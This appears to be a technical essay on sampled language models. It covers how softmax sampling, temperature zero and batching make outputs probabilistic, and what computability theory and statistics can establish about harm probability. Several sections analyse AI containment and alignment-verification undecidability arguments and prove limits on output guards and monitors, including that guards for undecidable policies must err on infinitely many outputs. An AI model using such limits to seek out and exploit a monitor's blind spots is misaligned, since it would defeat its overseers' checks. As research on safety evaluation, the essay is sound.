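# Sampled language models, undecidability and statistical guarantees about AI behavior

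## How a language model becomes a distribution over outputs

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. Chatbots usually pick the next fragment at random according to those likelihoods, add it to the text, and repeat. The same question can therefore get different answers, such as a refusal the first time and instructions the second.

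A claim that a sampled language model is safe is a claim about probabilities, so one harmless answer is weak evidence for it. Two older fields help determine what anyone can establish about the model's safety. Computability theory, which dates from the 1930s, studies which questions an algorithm can answer. Statistics provides ways to bound a probability from a limited number of trials. Applying either field requires an exact description of the model, which starts with a single step of text generation.

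### From scores to probabilities

The fragments are called tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for each token, its score (specialists say "logit"). Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

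$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a positive number that the operator chooses. A low temperature widens the gaps between tokens and a high one narrows them. Exponentials are never zero, so every token keeps some probability, however poor its score.

Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a user asks it for help stealing a password. The reply can open with "Sorry" (score 2), "I" (score 1) or "Sure" (score −4). At $T=1$ the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 0.018. They sum to 10.126, so "Sure" has probability 0.0018.

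| First token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1, top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 2 | 0.7297 | 0.8808 | 0.7311 |
| I | 1 | 0.2685 | 0.1192 | 0.2689 |
| Sure | −4 | 0.0018 | 0.000005 | 0 |

Halving the temperature makes "Sure" over 300 times rarer, but it still opens about one reply in 185,000. Only truncation reduces its probability to exactly zero. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1; the last column shows this for k = 2. Top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities together reach p, so the size of the group changes from step to step. In the toy model, the probabilities of "Sorry" and "I" add up to 0.9982, so p = 0.99 removes "Sure" and p = 0.999 keeps it. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling to improve text quality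 by cutting off what the paper calls the "unreliable tail" of improbable tokens.

Truncation removes one token at one step. The token "I" remains available, so a reply can still begin "I can walk you through it", and the zero in the table is therefore not a safety result.

### Whole outputs

Once the system has picked a token, it appends that token and the model computes fresh scores for the longer text. Generation ends when the model emits a special end token or reaches a length limit. By the chain rule of probability, a complete output $y = y_1, \dots, y_L$ for the prompt $x$ has the probability

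$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} P(y_\ell \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})$$

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) represents a language model's possible outputs as a tree. Each branch is a token with its probability, and each leaf is a complete output. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities along the path from the root to its leaf.

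A *sampler* is a language model together with its rule for choosing tokens (temperature, top-k, top-p). A sampler's *output distribution* is the set of probabilities it gives to all complete outputs for one fixed prompt. Changing the temperature leaves the model unchanged but produces a different sampler, with a different output distribution.

Products of this kind shrink fast. If every token of a 200-token reply has probability 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 7 in ten billion. Almost every individual output is therefore rare, and the useful quantity is usually the total probability of a large set of texts, such as all those that explain how to steal the password, rather than the probability of one exact text. There are a great many texts to sort into such sets, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ continuations of just 20 tokens (Hydari and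 Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

### The same system as a function of prompt and seed

Hydari and Iqbal describe the random choice at each step as a lookup. The sampler lays the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a number in that range, and picks the token whose interval contains it. In the toy model at $T=1$, "Sorry" covers 0 to 0.7297, "I" covers 0.7297 to 0.9982, and "Sure" covers the rest. With these probabilities, a draw of 0.9990 always gives "Sure", but at $T=0.5$ the same draw gives "I".

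We can collect all the random bits a run uses into one string $r$, called the *seed*. (In programming, a seed is usually a short number from which a deterministic generator produces such bits.) The prompt $x$ and the seed determine the output, so the sampler is a deterministic function $G(x, r)$. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) define a text generator this way in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. The possible outputs for $x$ are the values of $G(x, r)$ over all seeds $r$.

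The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. When $r$ is chosen by fair coin tosses, the probability of an output is the share of seeds that lead to it. But the descriptions suggest different questions. One is whether any seed produces a harmful output, which is the kind of question Amer and colleagues study. The other is what share of seeds produce one.

### Why temperature zero is often not deterministic

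An operator can avoid random sampling by setting the temperature to zero. The softmax formula would then divide by zero, so software treats this setting as a special case and takes the highest-scoring token at each step, a rule called greedy decoding. The seed is no longer used, and each prompt should have only one output.

In practice, a language model at temperature zero often gives several different outputs for the same prompt. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had run the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large Qwen3 model. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York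 City". The other differences came later in the text.

The cause is that computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition affects its result: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests affects how the hardware splits up its sums. The last digits of a model's scores therefore change with other people's traffic. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can swap first and second place, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also explains, and the model then continues a different text. Many engineers blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation because running the same batch again gives bit-for-bit the same scores.

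Running a prompt in a batch only sometimes changes its output. In a small experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the output from a batch of 8 first differed at token 58 from the output of the same prompt run alone, but the outputs from batches of 32 and 128 matched it exactly. Changing the number format can also change the output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different greedy outputs from the same model on the same hardware by switching between two 16-bit formats.

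Engineers can remove the dependence on the batch. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical completions by using routines that always add numbers in the same order. These routines are slower. On a smaller model, a test job that originally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of the lab's two versions. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, adopted the routines and reduced the average slowdown to about 34 percent, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). They also let the user set a seed for each request, which makes runs repeatable above temperature zero.

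Even at temperature zero, a deployed service can misbehave on a given prompt in some runs and not in others, which matters for safety testing. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful requests through four mid-sized models, five times each at temperature zero, and sorted the replies into refusal, partial compliance and compliance. Depending on the model, between 5 and 12 percent of the requests got more than one label. Larsen acknowledges that some of this variation is labeling noise, so the figures overstate how often the models' behavior changed.

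*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding also shifts the probabilities at higher temperatures. The effect per step is probably smaller there than under greedy decoding, because a change in the last digits of a token's score changes its probability by a similarly tiny amount, whereas under greedy decoding it can move the probability from 0 to 1. Even so, the sampler that a laboratory tests strictly includes the hardware, the number format and the load on the server.

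### The judge and the harm probability

The probability of harm depends on a *judge*, a function that labels each output harmful (1) or harmless (0). Nazeri and colleagues need only the judge's verdicts, so it can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. They also require that if the judge labels the opening of an output harmful, it labels every continuation harmful too. A banned-word list always meets this condition, but a person who reads the whole reply may not, because they might label a threat harmful on its own and harmless when the next sentence condemns it.

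The *harm probability* $p(x)$ is the probability that one output sampled for the fixed prompt $x$ gets the label 1:

$$p(x) = \sum_{y\,:\,J(y)=1} P(y \mid x)$$

where $J$ is the judge. Equivalently, it is the share of seeds $r$ for which $J(G(x,r)) = 1$. Everything in the formula depends on the judge, so where the judge errs, $p(x)$ is the probability of a label and may differ from the probability of harm.

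### Decidable and semidecidable questions

In computability theory, a yes-or-no question is *decidable* if one algorithm halts with the correct answer on every input. It is *semidecidable* if some algorithm halts on every "yes" case but may run forever on a "no" case. While that algorithm is still running, an observer can't tell whether it will ever halt, and so can't conclude that the answer is no.

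The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. The problem is semidecidable because if a program does stop, running it for long enough will show that. But a program that is still running after a year might stop later or might never stop.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the halting result to program behavior in general. If a property depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide which programs have it. Amer and colleagues apply the theorem to harmful actions. Whether a program ever performs one is semidecidable, because running the program will eventually reveal the action if it occurs. Whether it never does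 is not even semidecidable, so no procedure can confirm every safe program as safe without also passing some unsafe ones. The difficulty comes largely from the lack of a time limit. Whether a program deletes a file within its first thousand steps is decidable, because running it for a thousand steps gives the answer.

A sampler with a length limit always stops and has finitely many possible outputs. Given a judge that always returns a verdict, an algorithm could list every output, judge each one and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. As Nazeri and colleagues note, the list grows exponentially with the length limit, which makes the exact sum infeasible to compute for any realistic model.

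The judge's task can still be undecidable. Suppose the sampler writes computer code and the judge must decide whether that code would ever do damage when run, with no limit on time. No algorithm can decide this correctly for all programs. A practical judge runs the code for a minute, or guesses from its text, and so tests for a slightly different property.

### What a probability can range over

"This system is safe with 99 percent probability" can mean that 99 percent of the replies to one particular prompt are harmless, or that 99 percent of replies are harmless when the prompts vary. The 99 percent can also be the chance that the test's data did not mislead the people who ran it.

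In the first reading, the prompt stays fixed and only the seed varies, which gives the harm probability $p(x)$. In the second, the prompt comes from a stated distribution, such as last month's customer questions, and the *harm rate* is the average of $p(x)$ over that distribution. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that safety evaluations have mostly varied the prompts and taken one or a few outputs from each.

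Two models can have the same overall harm rate but differ in which prompts produce harm. Suppose model A has a 1 percent chance of harmful output on every prompt, while model B is safe on 99 prompts out of 100 and always harmful on the remaining one. Both have a harm rate of 1 percent. A test that draws prompts at random and takes one output from each cannot distinguish them, however large it is, because under either model each result is harmful with probability 0.01, independently of the others. Distinguishing them requires repeating prompts. Someone who gives model A the same prompt 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer, whereas model B will give either no harmful answers or 100. A filter that recognizes the harmful prompts would fix model B but not model A, which is equally risky on every prompt.

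The law of total variance puts the difference in numbers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses it to split the variation in a model's test scores into a part due to the questions and a part due to different answers to the same question. For harm labels the split reads

$$\text{total variance} = \mathrm{Var}_x[p(x)] + \mathrm{E}_x[\,p(x)(1-p(x))\,]$$

The total is 0.0099 for both models. All of it comes from the seed (the second term) in model A and from the prompts (the first term) in model B.

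Real models lie somewhere in between. Larsen collected 20 replies to each request from Llama 3.1 8B across four temperatures, and for 68 percent of the requests, all 20 replies got the same label. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, with 89 percent getting mixed labels. Some of the variation comes from changing the temperature as well as the seed. But at temperature 1 alone, with only five replies per request, 13 to 24 percent of requests still got mixed labels, depending on the model. Angell and colleagues found that models that looked safe under greedy decoding gave harmful outputs to many more prompts after 10,000 samples.

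*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) defines a failure probability for each combination of model, prompt and temperature. At temperature zero, it reports an average failure rate across prompts of about 5.5 percent, and Broadwater takes these failures as a sign of nondeterministic behavior. The average alone doesn't show this, because a deterministic model would have the same average if it failed every time on about one prompt in 18 and never on the others.

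The third reading concerns the data behind a guarantee. Anyone who tests a model, or calibrates a filter on sample outputs, works from one finite sample and could have drawn a different one. With 100 random prompts and one output from each, there is a 37 percent chance of seeing no harm, for both model A and model B. Guarantees therefore usually come with two numbers. The tolerated harm $\varepsilon$ is the harm probability or harm rate that the guarantee allows. The error chance $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the data are misleading and the stated bound is false. An error chance of 1 percent means that at most one in a hundred repetitions of the whole test, each with fresh data, would produce a false bound. It does not measure how often the model does harm, which is what $\varepsilon$ bounds.

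## Why random choices add no computing power

The halting problem and Rice's theorem concern ordinary programs, which do the same thing every time they run on the same input, whereas a sampler makes random choices. A theorem from 1956 shows that random choices don't let a machine compute anything that ordinary programs can't, apart from some exceptions that turn out not to help. The two results therefore still apply to language models, and a safety checker that makes random choices can't answer questions that no ordinary checker can.

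The theorem is about Turing machines, which are idealized computers with a finite program and unlimited memory. A *probabilistic Turing machine* can also toss a fair coin at each step. *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, 1956) compared which lists the two kinds of machine can print, including endless lists such as all the prime numbers.

A machine that tosses coins may print different lists on different runs, so we have to define which set it lists. Phillips, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, gives the two definitions used in the 1956 paper. Under the first, the set consists of the items that the machine eventually prints with probability above one half. Under the second, the machine must have some chance, however small, of printing exactly that set, in any order. The theorem is that if the coin is fair, a machine without coins can list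 any set that a coin-tossing machine can list under either definition.

### Trying every sequence of tosses

The proof is simplest for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a probabilistic machine M answers every input correctly with probability above one half. A deterministic machine can find the same answer by simulating M on both results of one coin toss, then on all four sequences of two tosses, all eight sequences of three, and so on. At each length, it computes the share of sequences on which M has already answered "yes" and the share on which it has answered "no". When the share for one answer exceeds one half, the deterministic machine gives that answer and halts.

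These shares never fall as the sequences get longer, because M's answers are final. The share for the right answer approaches that answer's full probability, which is above one half, so it passes one half at some finite length, while the share for the wrong answer never does.

Suppose M tosses a coin until it gets heads, then answers "yes" if the number of tosses is odd and "no" if it is even. It answers "yes" with probability 2/3. After one toss the shares are 1/2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", after two tosses 1/2 and 1/4, and after three tosses 5/8 and 1/4. The simulation therefore halts at length three with "yes", although M could toss tails forever.

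For lists, the simulating machine prints an item as soon as the item's share exceeds one half, and then carries on with longer sequences.

The simulation works even if M is right only 50.0001 percent of the time, because it computes each answer's share exactly. Someone who ran M with real coins would need an enormous number of runs to see which answer was ahead. But the simulation can take a very long time, since a hundred tosses have about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible sequences, and de Leeuw and colleagues warned that their results have no bearing on the relative speed of the two kinds of machine. Bienvenu (2013), in *Probabilistic algorithms in computability theory*, compares their question with BPP = P, the famous open problem of whether an ordinary machine can solve in polynomial time every yes-or-no problem that a coin-tossing machine can solve in polynomial time with a small chance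 of error.

### When the machine is usually wrong

The majority count fails for a machine that prints the right list only 1 percent of the time, because wrong lists can determine the majority. We can solve this by setting the first few tosses in advance, to values after which the machine prints the right list more than half the time.

One of Phillips's example machines counts the tails before the first heads and uses that number to choose which function to compute. It computes function 3 only after tails, tails, tails, heads, which has probability 1/16. If a programmer replaces the first four tosses with that sequence, the machine computes function 3 every time.

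The Lebesgue density theorem guarantees that such a run always exists. Let $E$ be the set of infinite toss sequences on which the machine prints exactly the set $S$, and let $q > 0$ be the probability of $E$. We can choose finite opening runs, none of which extends another, so that every sequence in $E$ begins with one of them and their total probability is less than $2q$. If $E$ made up at most half of the continuations of every chosen run, its probability would be at most half of that total, and so less than $q$. This contradicts the definition of $q$, so at least one chosen run has more than half of its continuations in $E$.

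The programmer builds this run into the machine, which tosses real coins only after the run ends. The new machine prints exactly $S$ with probability above one half. Each member of $S$ therefore appears with probability above one half, and any other item with probability below one half, so the majority count now works. The proof shows that a suitable run exists but not how to find it, so the theorem gives no way to convert an arbitrary coin-tossing program into an ordinary one.

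The same argument covers infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, a result Bienvenu credits jointly to the 1956 paper and to the logician Gerald Sacks. If a coin-tossing machine prints one particular infinite sequence with probability above zero, an ordinary program can print it too. Once the opening run of coin tosses is fixed, the program finds each digit in turn by majority count.

### Where the theorem stops

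De Leeuw and colleagues proved that a coin does add power if its probability of heads is an *uncomputable* number, meaning one whose digits no program can print one after another. Programs can do this for 1/2 and π. The machine tosses the coin many times and works out the digits of the bias from the share of heads. In Phillips's example, the machine uses $100^s$ tosses for binary digit number $s$. The typical error of the measured share is then at most about $10^{-s}$, far smaller than the digit's place value of $2^{-s}$. If the digits encoded answers to the halting problem, the machine could eventually find them, but the tenth digit alone would take $10^{20}$ tosses, or more than 3,000 years at a billion tosses per second.

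Nobody knows how to make a coin whose bias has digits that encode the answers to useful questions. The bias of a physical noise source may well be uncomputable, since almost all real numbers are, but nobody would know which questions its digits could be used to answer. A sampler's token probabilities are computable because a program produces them.

The theorem applies to a target sequence chosen in advance, and any uncomputable target has probability zero of appearing. Phillips ends his slides with a different objection, that a machine printing its own fair coin tosses prints an uncomputable sequence with probability 1. This seems to contradict the theorem. The probability is 1 because there are only countably many programs, and therefore only countably many computable sequences, and the tosses produce each of these with probability zero. Bienvenu answers that the result is not reproducible,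 because a second run almost surely prints a different sequence.

Coins can therefore help when any one of many answers will do. Bienvenu illustrates this with a shop whose fireworks may be duds. A customer can test some before buying one, and succeeds by either finding a dud during testing or buying a firework that works. If the customer follows a fixed plan, an owner who knows it can make the firework the customer will buy the only dud. With nine fireworks, the customer can instead pick a random number $k$ from 1 to 10, test the first $k-1$ and buy the next (or test all nine if $k$ is 10). This succeeds with probability at least 9/10. With "test a firework" replaced by "wait for a program to halt", the same method lets a coin-tossing machine construct, with positive probability, a function that no computable function bounds from above, which no ordinary program can do.

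Whether a given program is safe has only one right answer, so this loophole is closed to a safety checker.

### What undecidability arguments about AI assume

Several papers use the halting problem to argue that nobody can verify or contain advanced AI. The best known is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues. They suppose that an algorithm, Harm(R, D), can determine whether program R would harm humans when run on input D. They then write a program, HaltHarm, that runs any Turing machine T on its input and then executes a routine that harms humans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts, so Harm would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist. They conclude that containment, which they define as stopping a superintelligent machine when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise, is impossible to compute.

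The proof is valid, but it shows that no algorithm is right about *every* program. For one program and one input, either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right, even if nobody knows which. To apply the result to a single superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any Turing machine, accepts unlimited inputs, and has a harmful operation in its programming language. These assumptions are not quite enough, because the proof requires a machine that will run whatever program its input describes and then do harm if that program halts. A cloud server that runs customers' code in a sealed environment can simulate any Turing machine, memory permitting, without harming anyone afterwards. A superintelligence might behave as the proof requires, but its ability to run any program does not imply that it will.

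Their definition of containment also requires a prediction before the program runs. HaltHarm is easy to contain without one, because a monitor can let it run and block the call to the harmful routine. Amer and colleagues prove more generally that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a specified list of harmful actions if it sees every action and can stop it. This no longer works when the harm comes from delivering a text, because the monitor must then determine whether the text itself is harmful.

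*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about alignment, which it defines through a computable judge of each input and output. Suppose a verifier could read any model's code and report whether the judge would approve all the model's outputs. Someone could then write a model that runs a copy of the verifier on the model's own code. The verifier would be wrong about this model whichever verdict it gave, because the model would produce an output the judge rejects if the verdict were "aligned", and only outputs the judge approves if it were "misaligned".

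The argument assumes that the verifier must handle arbitrary models, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues acknowledge, and that memory is unlimited. Real computers have finite memory and so finitely many states. The journal version of their paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), replies that checking one finite computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it. That would make verification require more computing resources, but it wouldn't make it impossible. The model that defeats the verifier also contains it, and so must be at least as big. The argument therefore doesn't refute a verifier that handles only models smaller than itself.

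Melo and colleagues do not conclude that safe AI is impossible. A standard neural network performs a fixed number of operations and always halts, so its alignment can be decided by checking every input, though this is far too slow to be practical. They prefer to run the judge on each output and replace any rejected output with a harmless dummy. The resulting system satisfies the judge by construction, but writing a good judge remains a problem. The 2024 version adds a warning about agents, which are systems that call a language model repeatedly in a loop. Capping tokens makes each call halt, but the loop may still run forever unless the total number of steps is also capped.

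Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, disputes this solution. He grants that safety is decidable for any single finite system but cites Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. He argues that a system that rewrites itself needs a guarantee for whatever it may become. That seems too strong for a system with fixed memory. A machine with $b$ bits of memory has at most $2^b$ states however often it rewrites its own code, so questions about it stay decidable, even if answering them would take far too much computation to be practical. His objection applies only if the system can keep acquiring memory.

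These proofs still hold when the program or the checker makes random choices. An ordinary program is a probabilistic program that ignores its coin tosses, so a checker for all samplers would also have to be right about HaltHarm. By the 1956 theorem, if a checker used coin tosses and was right more than half the time on every program, there would be an ordinary checker that was always right, which the proofs rule out.

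### Guards for a model that can write anything

Deployed systems often check single outputs instead of whole models. Amer and colleagues analyze this case in their November 2026 report, which has not been peer reviewed. A *guard* is a program that reads a prompt and an output and either blocks or passes the output. A *policy* is a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard is *exact* if it blocks all of these and nothing else. The main theorem concerns a generator that can emit every finite string, given the right prompt and seed. For such a generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

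An algorithm that decides the policy is already an exact guard. Conversely, an exact guard can be used to build an algorithm that decides the policy. To determine whether a string $w$ is forbidden, the algorithm tries all pairs of prompt and seed in a fixed order until the generator produces $w$. The search ends because every string is a possible output. The algorithm then returns the guard's verdict on $w$ for that prompt.

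If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs, because otherwise a programmer could make the guard exact by adding a finite list of corrections. For the same reason, a guard that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many harmless outputs. These limits don't apply to a ban on certain phrases, which is decidable. They do apply to a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action, which is undecidable. A ban on exactly the false sentences of arithmetic is also undecidable, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

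Many guards are themselves sampled language models, which may block a text on one run and pass it on the next. Amer and colleagues show that for an undecidable policy, every randomized guard has some output on which its verdict is wrong with probability at least 1/2. They treat the guard's random choices as coin tosses and require it to halt on every sequence of tosses. The tree of possible sequences then has no endless branch, and because it splits in two at each toss, König's lemma implies that it is finite. A program can therefore compute the exact probability that the guard blocks a given output. If the guard erred with probability below 1/2 on every output, a program that blocked whenever this probability exceeded 1/2 would always be right, which the main theorem rules out.

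Amer and colleagues note that this is the majority count from 1956. The value 1/2 is the best possible, because a guard that ignores the text and tosses a fair coin is wrong exactly half the time on every output.

Neither theorem gives a lower bound on how often a guard errs in use. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of outputs has more than 99.9 percent of the probability. A guard could store the correct verdict for each of these and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden output, and it would wrongly block a permitted one less than once in a thousand outputs. Nobody could build this guard for a real chatbot, because almost every individual reply is rare and the set would be far too large to store. If the policy is undecidable, there is also no algorithm that can compute the verdicts for every such set. Still, the example shows that undecidability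 alone implies nothing about average error. The infinitely many mistakes could all be on outputs that almost never occur, although an attacker might look for them.

Amer and colleagues therefore advise against demanding zero violations of rules about what an output means or causes. Such a rule should specify how many errors are acceptable, in what kind of use, and against what kind of attacker.

### What a length limit changes

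Every real language model has a maximum output length, so it cannot produce every string and the guard theorem does not apply to it. Its forbidden outputs form a finite set, which is decidable because a program can store it as a table. An exact guard therefore exists for each length limit.

That statement is weaker than it sounds, because the right table can exist even if no one can write it down. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take a length limit $n$ and produce the exact guard for strings up to that length. Anyone with such an algorithm could decide the policy for any string by measuring its length, producing the guard for that length and running it on the string.

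The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues discuss, shows how hard it can be to fill in even a small table. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most marks on the tape among all machines with $n$ internal states that start on a blank tape and eventually halt. For each $n$ some algorithm can identify the busy beavers, but the algorithm must become more complex without limit as $n$ grows. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the answer was known only for fewer than five states. Mathematicians settled the five-state case in 2024, confirming as the busy beaver a machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting, and the six-state case remains open. A five-state machine can be written in fewer than 40 characters, so a chatbot limited to a few dozen tokens could output programs whose behavior took mathematicians decades to work out.

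The difficulty comes from asking what a program would *ever* do, so a policy with a time limit avoids it. If the sampler has a length limit and the judge always halts, the answer can be computed, but doing so may still take too long to be practical. Amer and colleagues cite work by Ball and colleagues showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient filters may not exist even where exact ones do.

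### Seeds from a deterministic generator

Most software that samples from a language model uses a *pseudorandom generator* instead of coin tosses. This is a deterministic program that expands a short starting number, perhaps 128 bits long, into as many bits as the run needs. These bits serve as the seed $r$ in $G(x, r)$.

This rules out nearly all the texts that true coin tosses could produce. A 128-bit starting number has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ values, so a prompt has at most that many different replies, far fewer than the possible continuations of 20 tokens. The meaning of the harm probability also changes slightly, from the share of all coin sequences that lead to harm to the share of starting numbers that do. We write the new value as $\tilde p(x)$.

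For any judge that runs in a feasible time, $\tilde p(x)$ should nevertheless be very close to $p(x)$. A cryptographic generator aims to produce bits that no feasible test can tell from coin tosses. The sampler and the judge together form such a test: feed in the bits, generate the reply, and report whether the judge labels it harmful. With true coin tosses the test reports harm with probability $p(x)$, and with generated bits it does so with probability $\tilde p(x)$. If these differed noticeably, the test would tell the two sources apart. So if no feasible test can separate them by more than $\eta$, then

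$$|\tilde p(x) - p(x)| \le \eta$$

The judge's computation has to be feasible. An infeasible judge could label a long reply harmful exactly when some starting number would produce it. It would label every long reply from the pseudorandom sampler harmful and almost none from a sampler with real coins, but it might have to try all $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ starting numbers to reach a verdict. Classifiers and human moderators don't run such a search.

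Nobody has proved that any generator passes all feasible tests, so even for cryptographic generators this is an assumption, though a well-tested one. Many ordinary generators are known to fail some tests. For example, an observer who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs from the Mersenne Twister, which Python's standard random module uses, can predict all the later ones. A harm classifier is very unlikely to pick up that kind of pattern, but the inequality is no longer guaranteed. The inequality also bounds only the difference between the two probabilities, so it is of little use for harms much rarer than $\eta$. A harm with probability $\eta/1000$ under true coin tosses could be impossible with the generator, or about a thousand times more likely.

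The starting number must also change from run to run. If a tester uses the same one for 1,000 runs of a prompt on a server whose arithmetic is fully repeatable, all 1,000 replies will be identical and count as only one sample.

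## Which questions about a random program can be answered

An ordinary program either does something harmful at some point or never does. A program that tosses coins does so with some probability $p$, and a safety claim about it usually compares $p$ with a threshold $q$, such as one in a million. No algorithm can make this comparison correctly for every program, because the question is already undecidable for ordinary programs, where $p$ is 0 or 1. For some comparisons, a long enough simulation will always confirm a "yes", but for others, no simulation can confirm either answer.

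### Programs with no time limit

The simulation behind the 1956 theorem, which tries every sequence of coin tosses, can compute for each number of steps $t$ the probability $p_t$ that the program does harm within its first $t$ steps. As $t$ grows, $p_t$ never falls and approaches $p$. If $p$ is greater than $q$, then $p_t$ passes $q$ after finitely many steps and the simulation halts with the answer "yes". If $p$ is at most $q$, the simulation runs forever. The question "is $p > q$?" is therefore semidecidable. A safety team usually wants to claim that $p$ is at most $q$, and the simulation will eventually refute that claim if it is false but can never confirm it.

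Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination*, prove that no other method avoids this limit. From any ordinary program Q, we can build a random program that tosses a coin. On heads it does harm at once, and on tails it runs Q and does harm only if Q halts. Its probability of harm, $p$, is 1 if Q halts and 1/2 if Q runs forever. An algorithm that confirmed every true claim of the form "$p$ is at most 1/2" could therefore confirm that Q runs forever whenever Q does, which Turing's theorem rules out.

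A tester can also bound $p$ from above. Let $h_t$ be the probability that the program has stopped harmlessly within $t$ steps. Then $p$ lies between $p_t$ and $1-h_t$, and the width of this interval is the probability that the program is still running after $t$ steps without having done harm. If the program stops with probability 1, the width shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, so the tester can compute $p$ to any accuracy. In the example above, if Q runs forever, the interval stays at 1/2 to 1 however long the simulation continues.

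### Stopping with probability 1

A program terminates almost surely if it stops with probability 1. An example is a program that tosses a fair coin until it gets heads. No fixed number of tosses guarantees that it stops, but the chance that it is still running after $n$ tosses is $2^{-n}$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

Kaminski and Katoen show that deciding almost-sure termination, meaning whether a program stops with probability 1, is harder than the halting problem. Specifically, it is $\Pi^0_2$-complete. A question belongs to the class $\Pi^0_2$ if "yes" means that *for every* $y$ *there is* a $z$ that passes some test an algorithm can carry out. Here, "yes" means that for every tolerance $y$, however small, there is a number of steps $z$ after which the probability that the program is still running is below $y$. "Complete" means that a program can translate every other question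 in the class into this one. A simulation can confirm one tolerance after another, but it can't confirm a "yes" because there are infinitely many tolerances. It can't confirm a "no" either, because a program that is still running with probability 0.1 after a billion steps might still stop eventually with probability 1.

The proof again adds coin tosses to an ordinary program Q. The new program picks a positive whole number $i$ with probability $2^{-i}$ and runs Q on input $i$. Every input has some chance of being picked, so the new program stops with probability 1 exactly when Q halts on all of them. For example, Q could repeatedly halve its number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, and stop on reaching 1. The Collatz conjecture, unsolved since the 1930s, is that this Q halts on every input. Checking that Q halts on the first 20 inputs is enough to show that the random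 program stops with probability above 0.999999, but showing that the probability is exactly 1 would require proving the conjecture.

A program can also stop with probability 1 and still take infinitely long on average. Suppose it tosses a fair coin until heads comes up on toss $n$, and then idles for $2^n$ steps. Each value of $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$ and so adds 1 to the average idling time, which is infinite because there are infinitely many values. Deciding whether the average running time is finite is $\Sigma^0_2$-complete. Questions in this class have the answer "yes" exactly when there is a $y$ such that every $z$ passes a computable test. Here $y$ is a bound, and the test checks that the average is at most $y$ when only the first $z$ steps of each run are counted.

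To prove this, Kaminski and Katoen describe a program that simulates Q on one input after another, tossing a coin after each step to decide whether to go on. Whenever Q halts on an input, the program idles for $2^x$ steps, where $x$ is the number of tosses so far. The program gets that far with probability $2^{-x}$, so each pause adds 1 to the average running time. If Q never halts on some input, the program can't move past that input, so the pauses stop and the average is finite. Otherwise, the pauses keep adding to the average without end, and it is infinite.

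| Question about a program with no time limit | Class | What "yes" means |
|---|---|---|
| Is $p > q$? | $\Sigma^0_1$ (semidecidable) | Some finite simulation shows it |
| Is $p \le q$? | $\Pi^0_1$ | No finite simulation refutes it |
| Is $p < q$? | $\Sigma^0_2$ | For some $q'$ below $q$, no finite simulation refutes $p \le q'$ |
| Is the average running time finite? | $\Sigma^0_2$ | Some ceiling holds for every number of steps |
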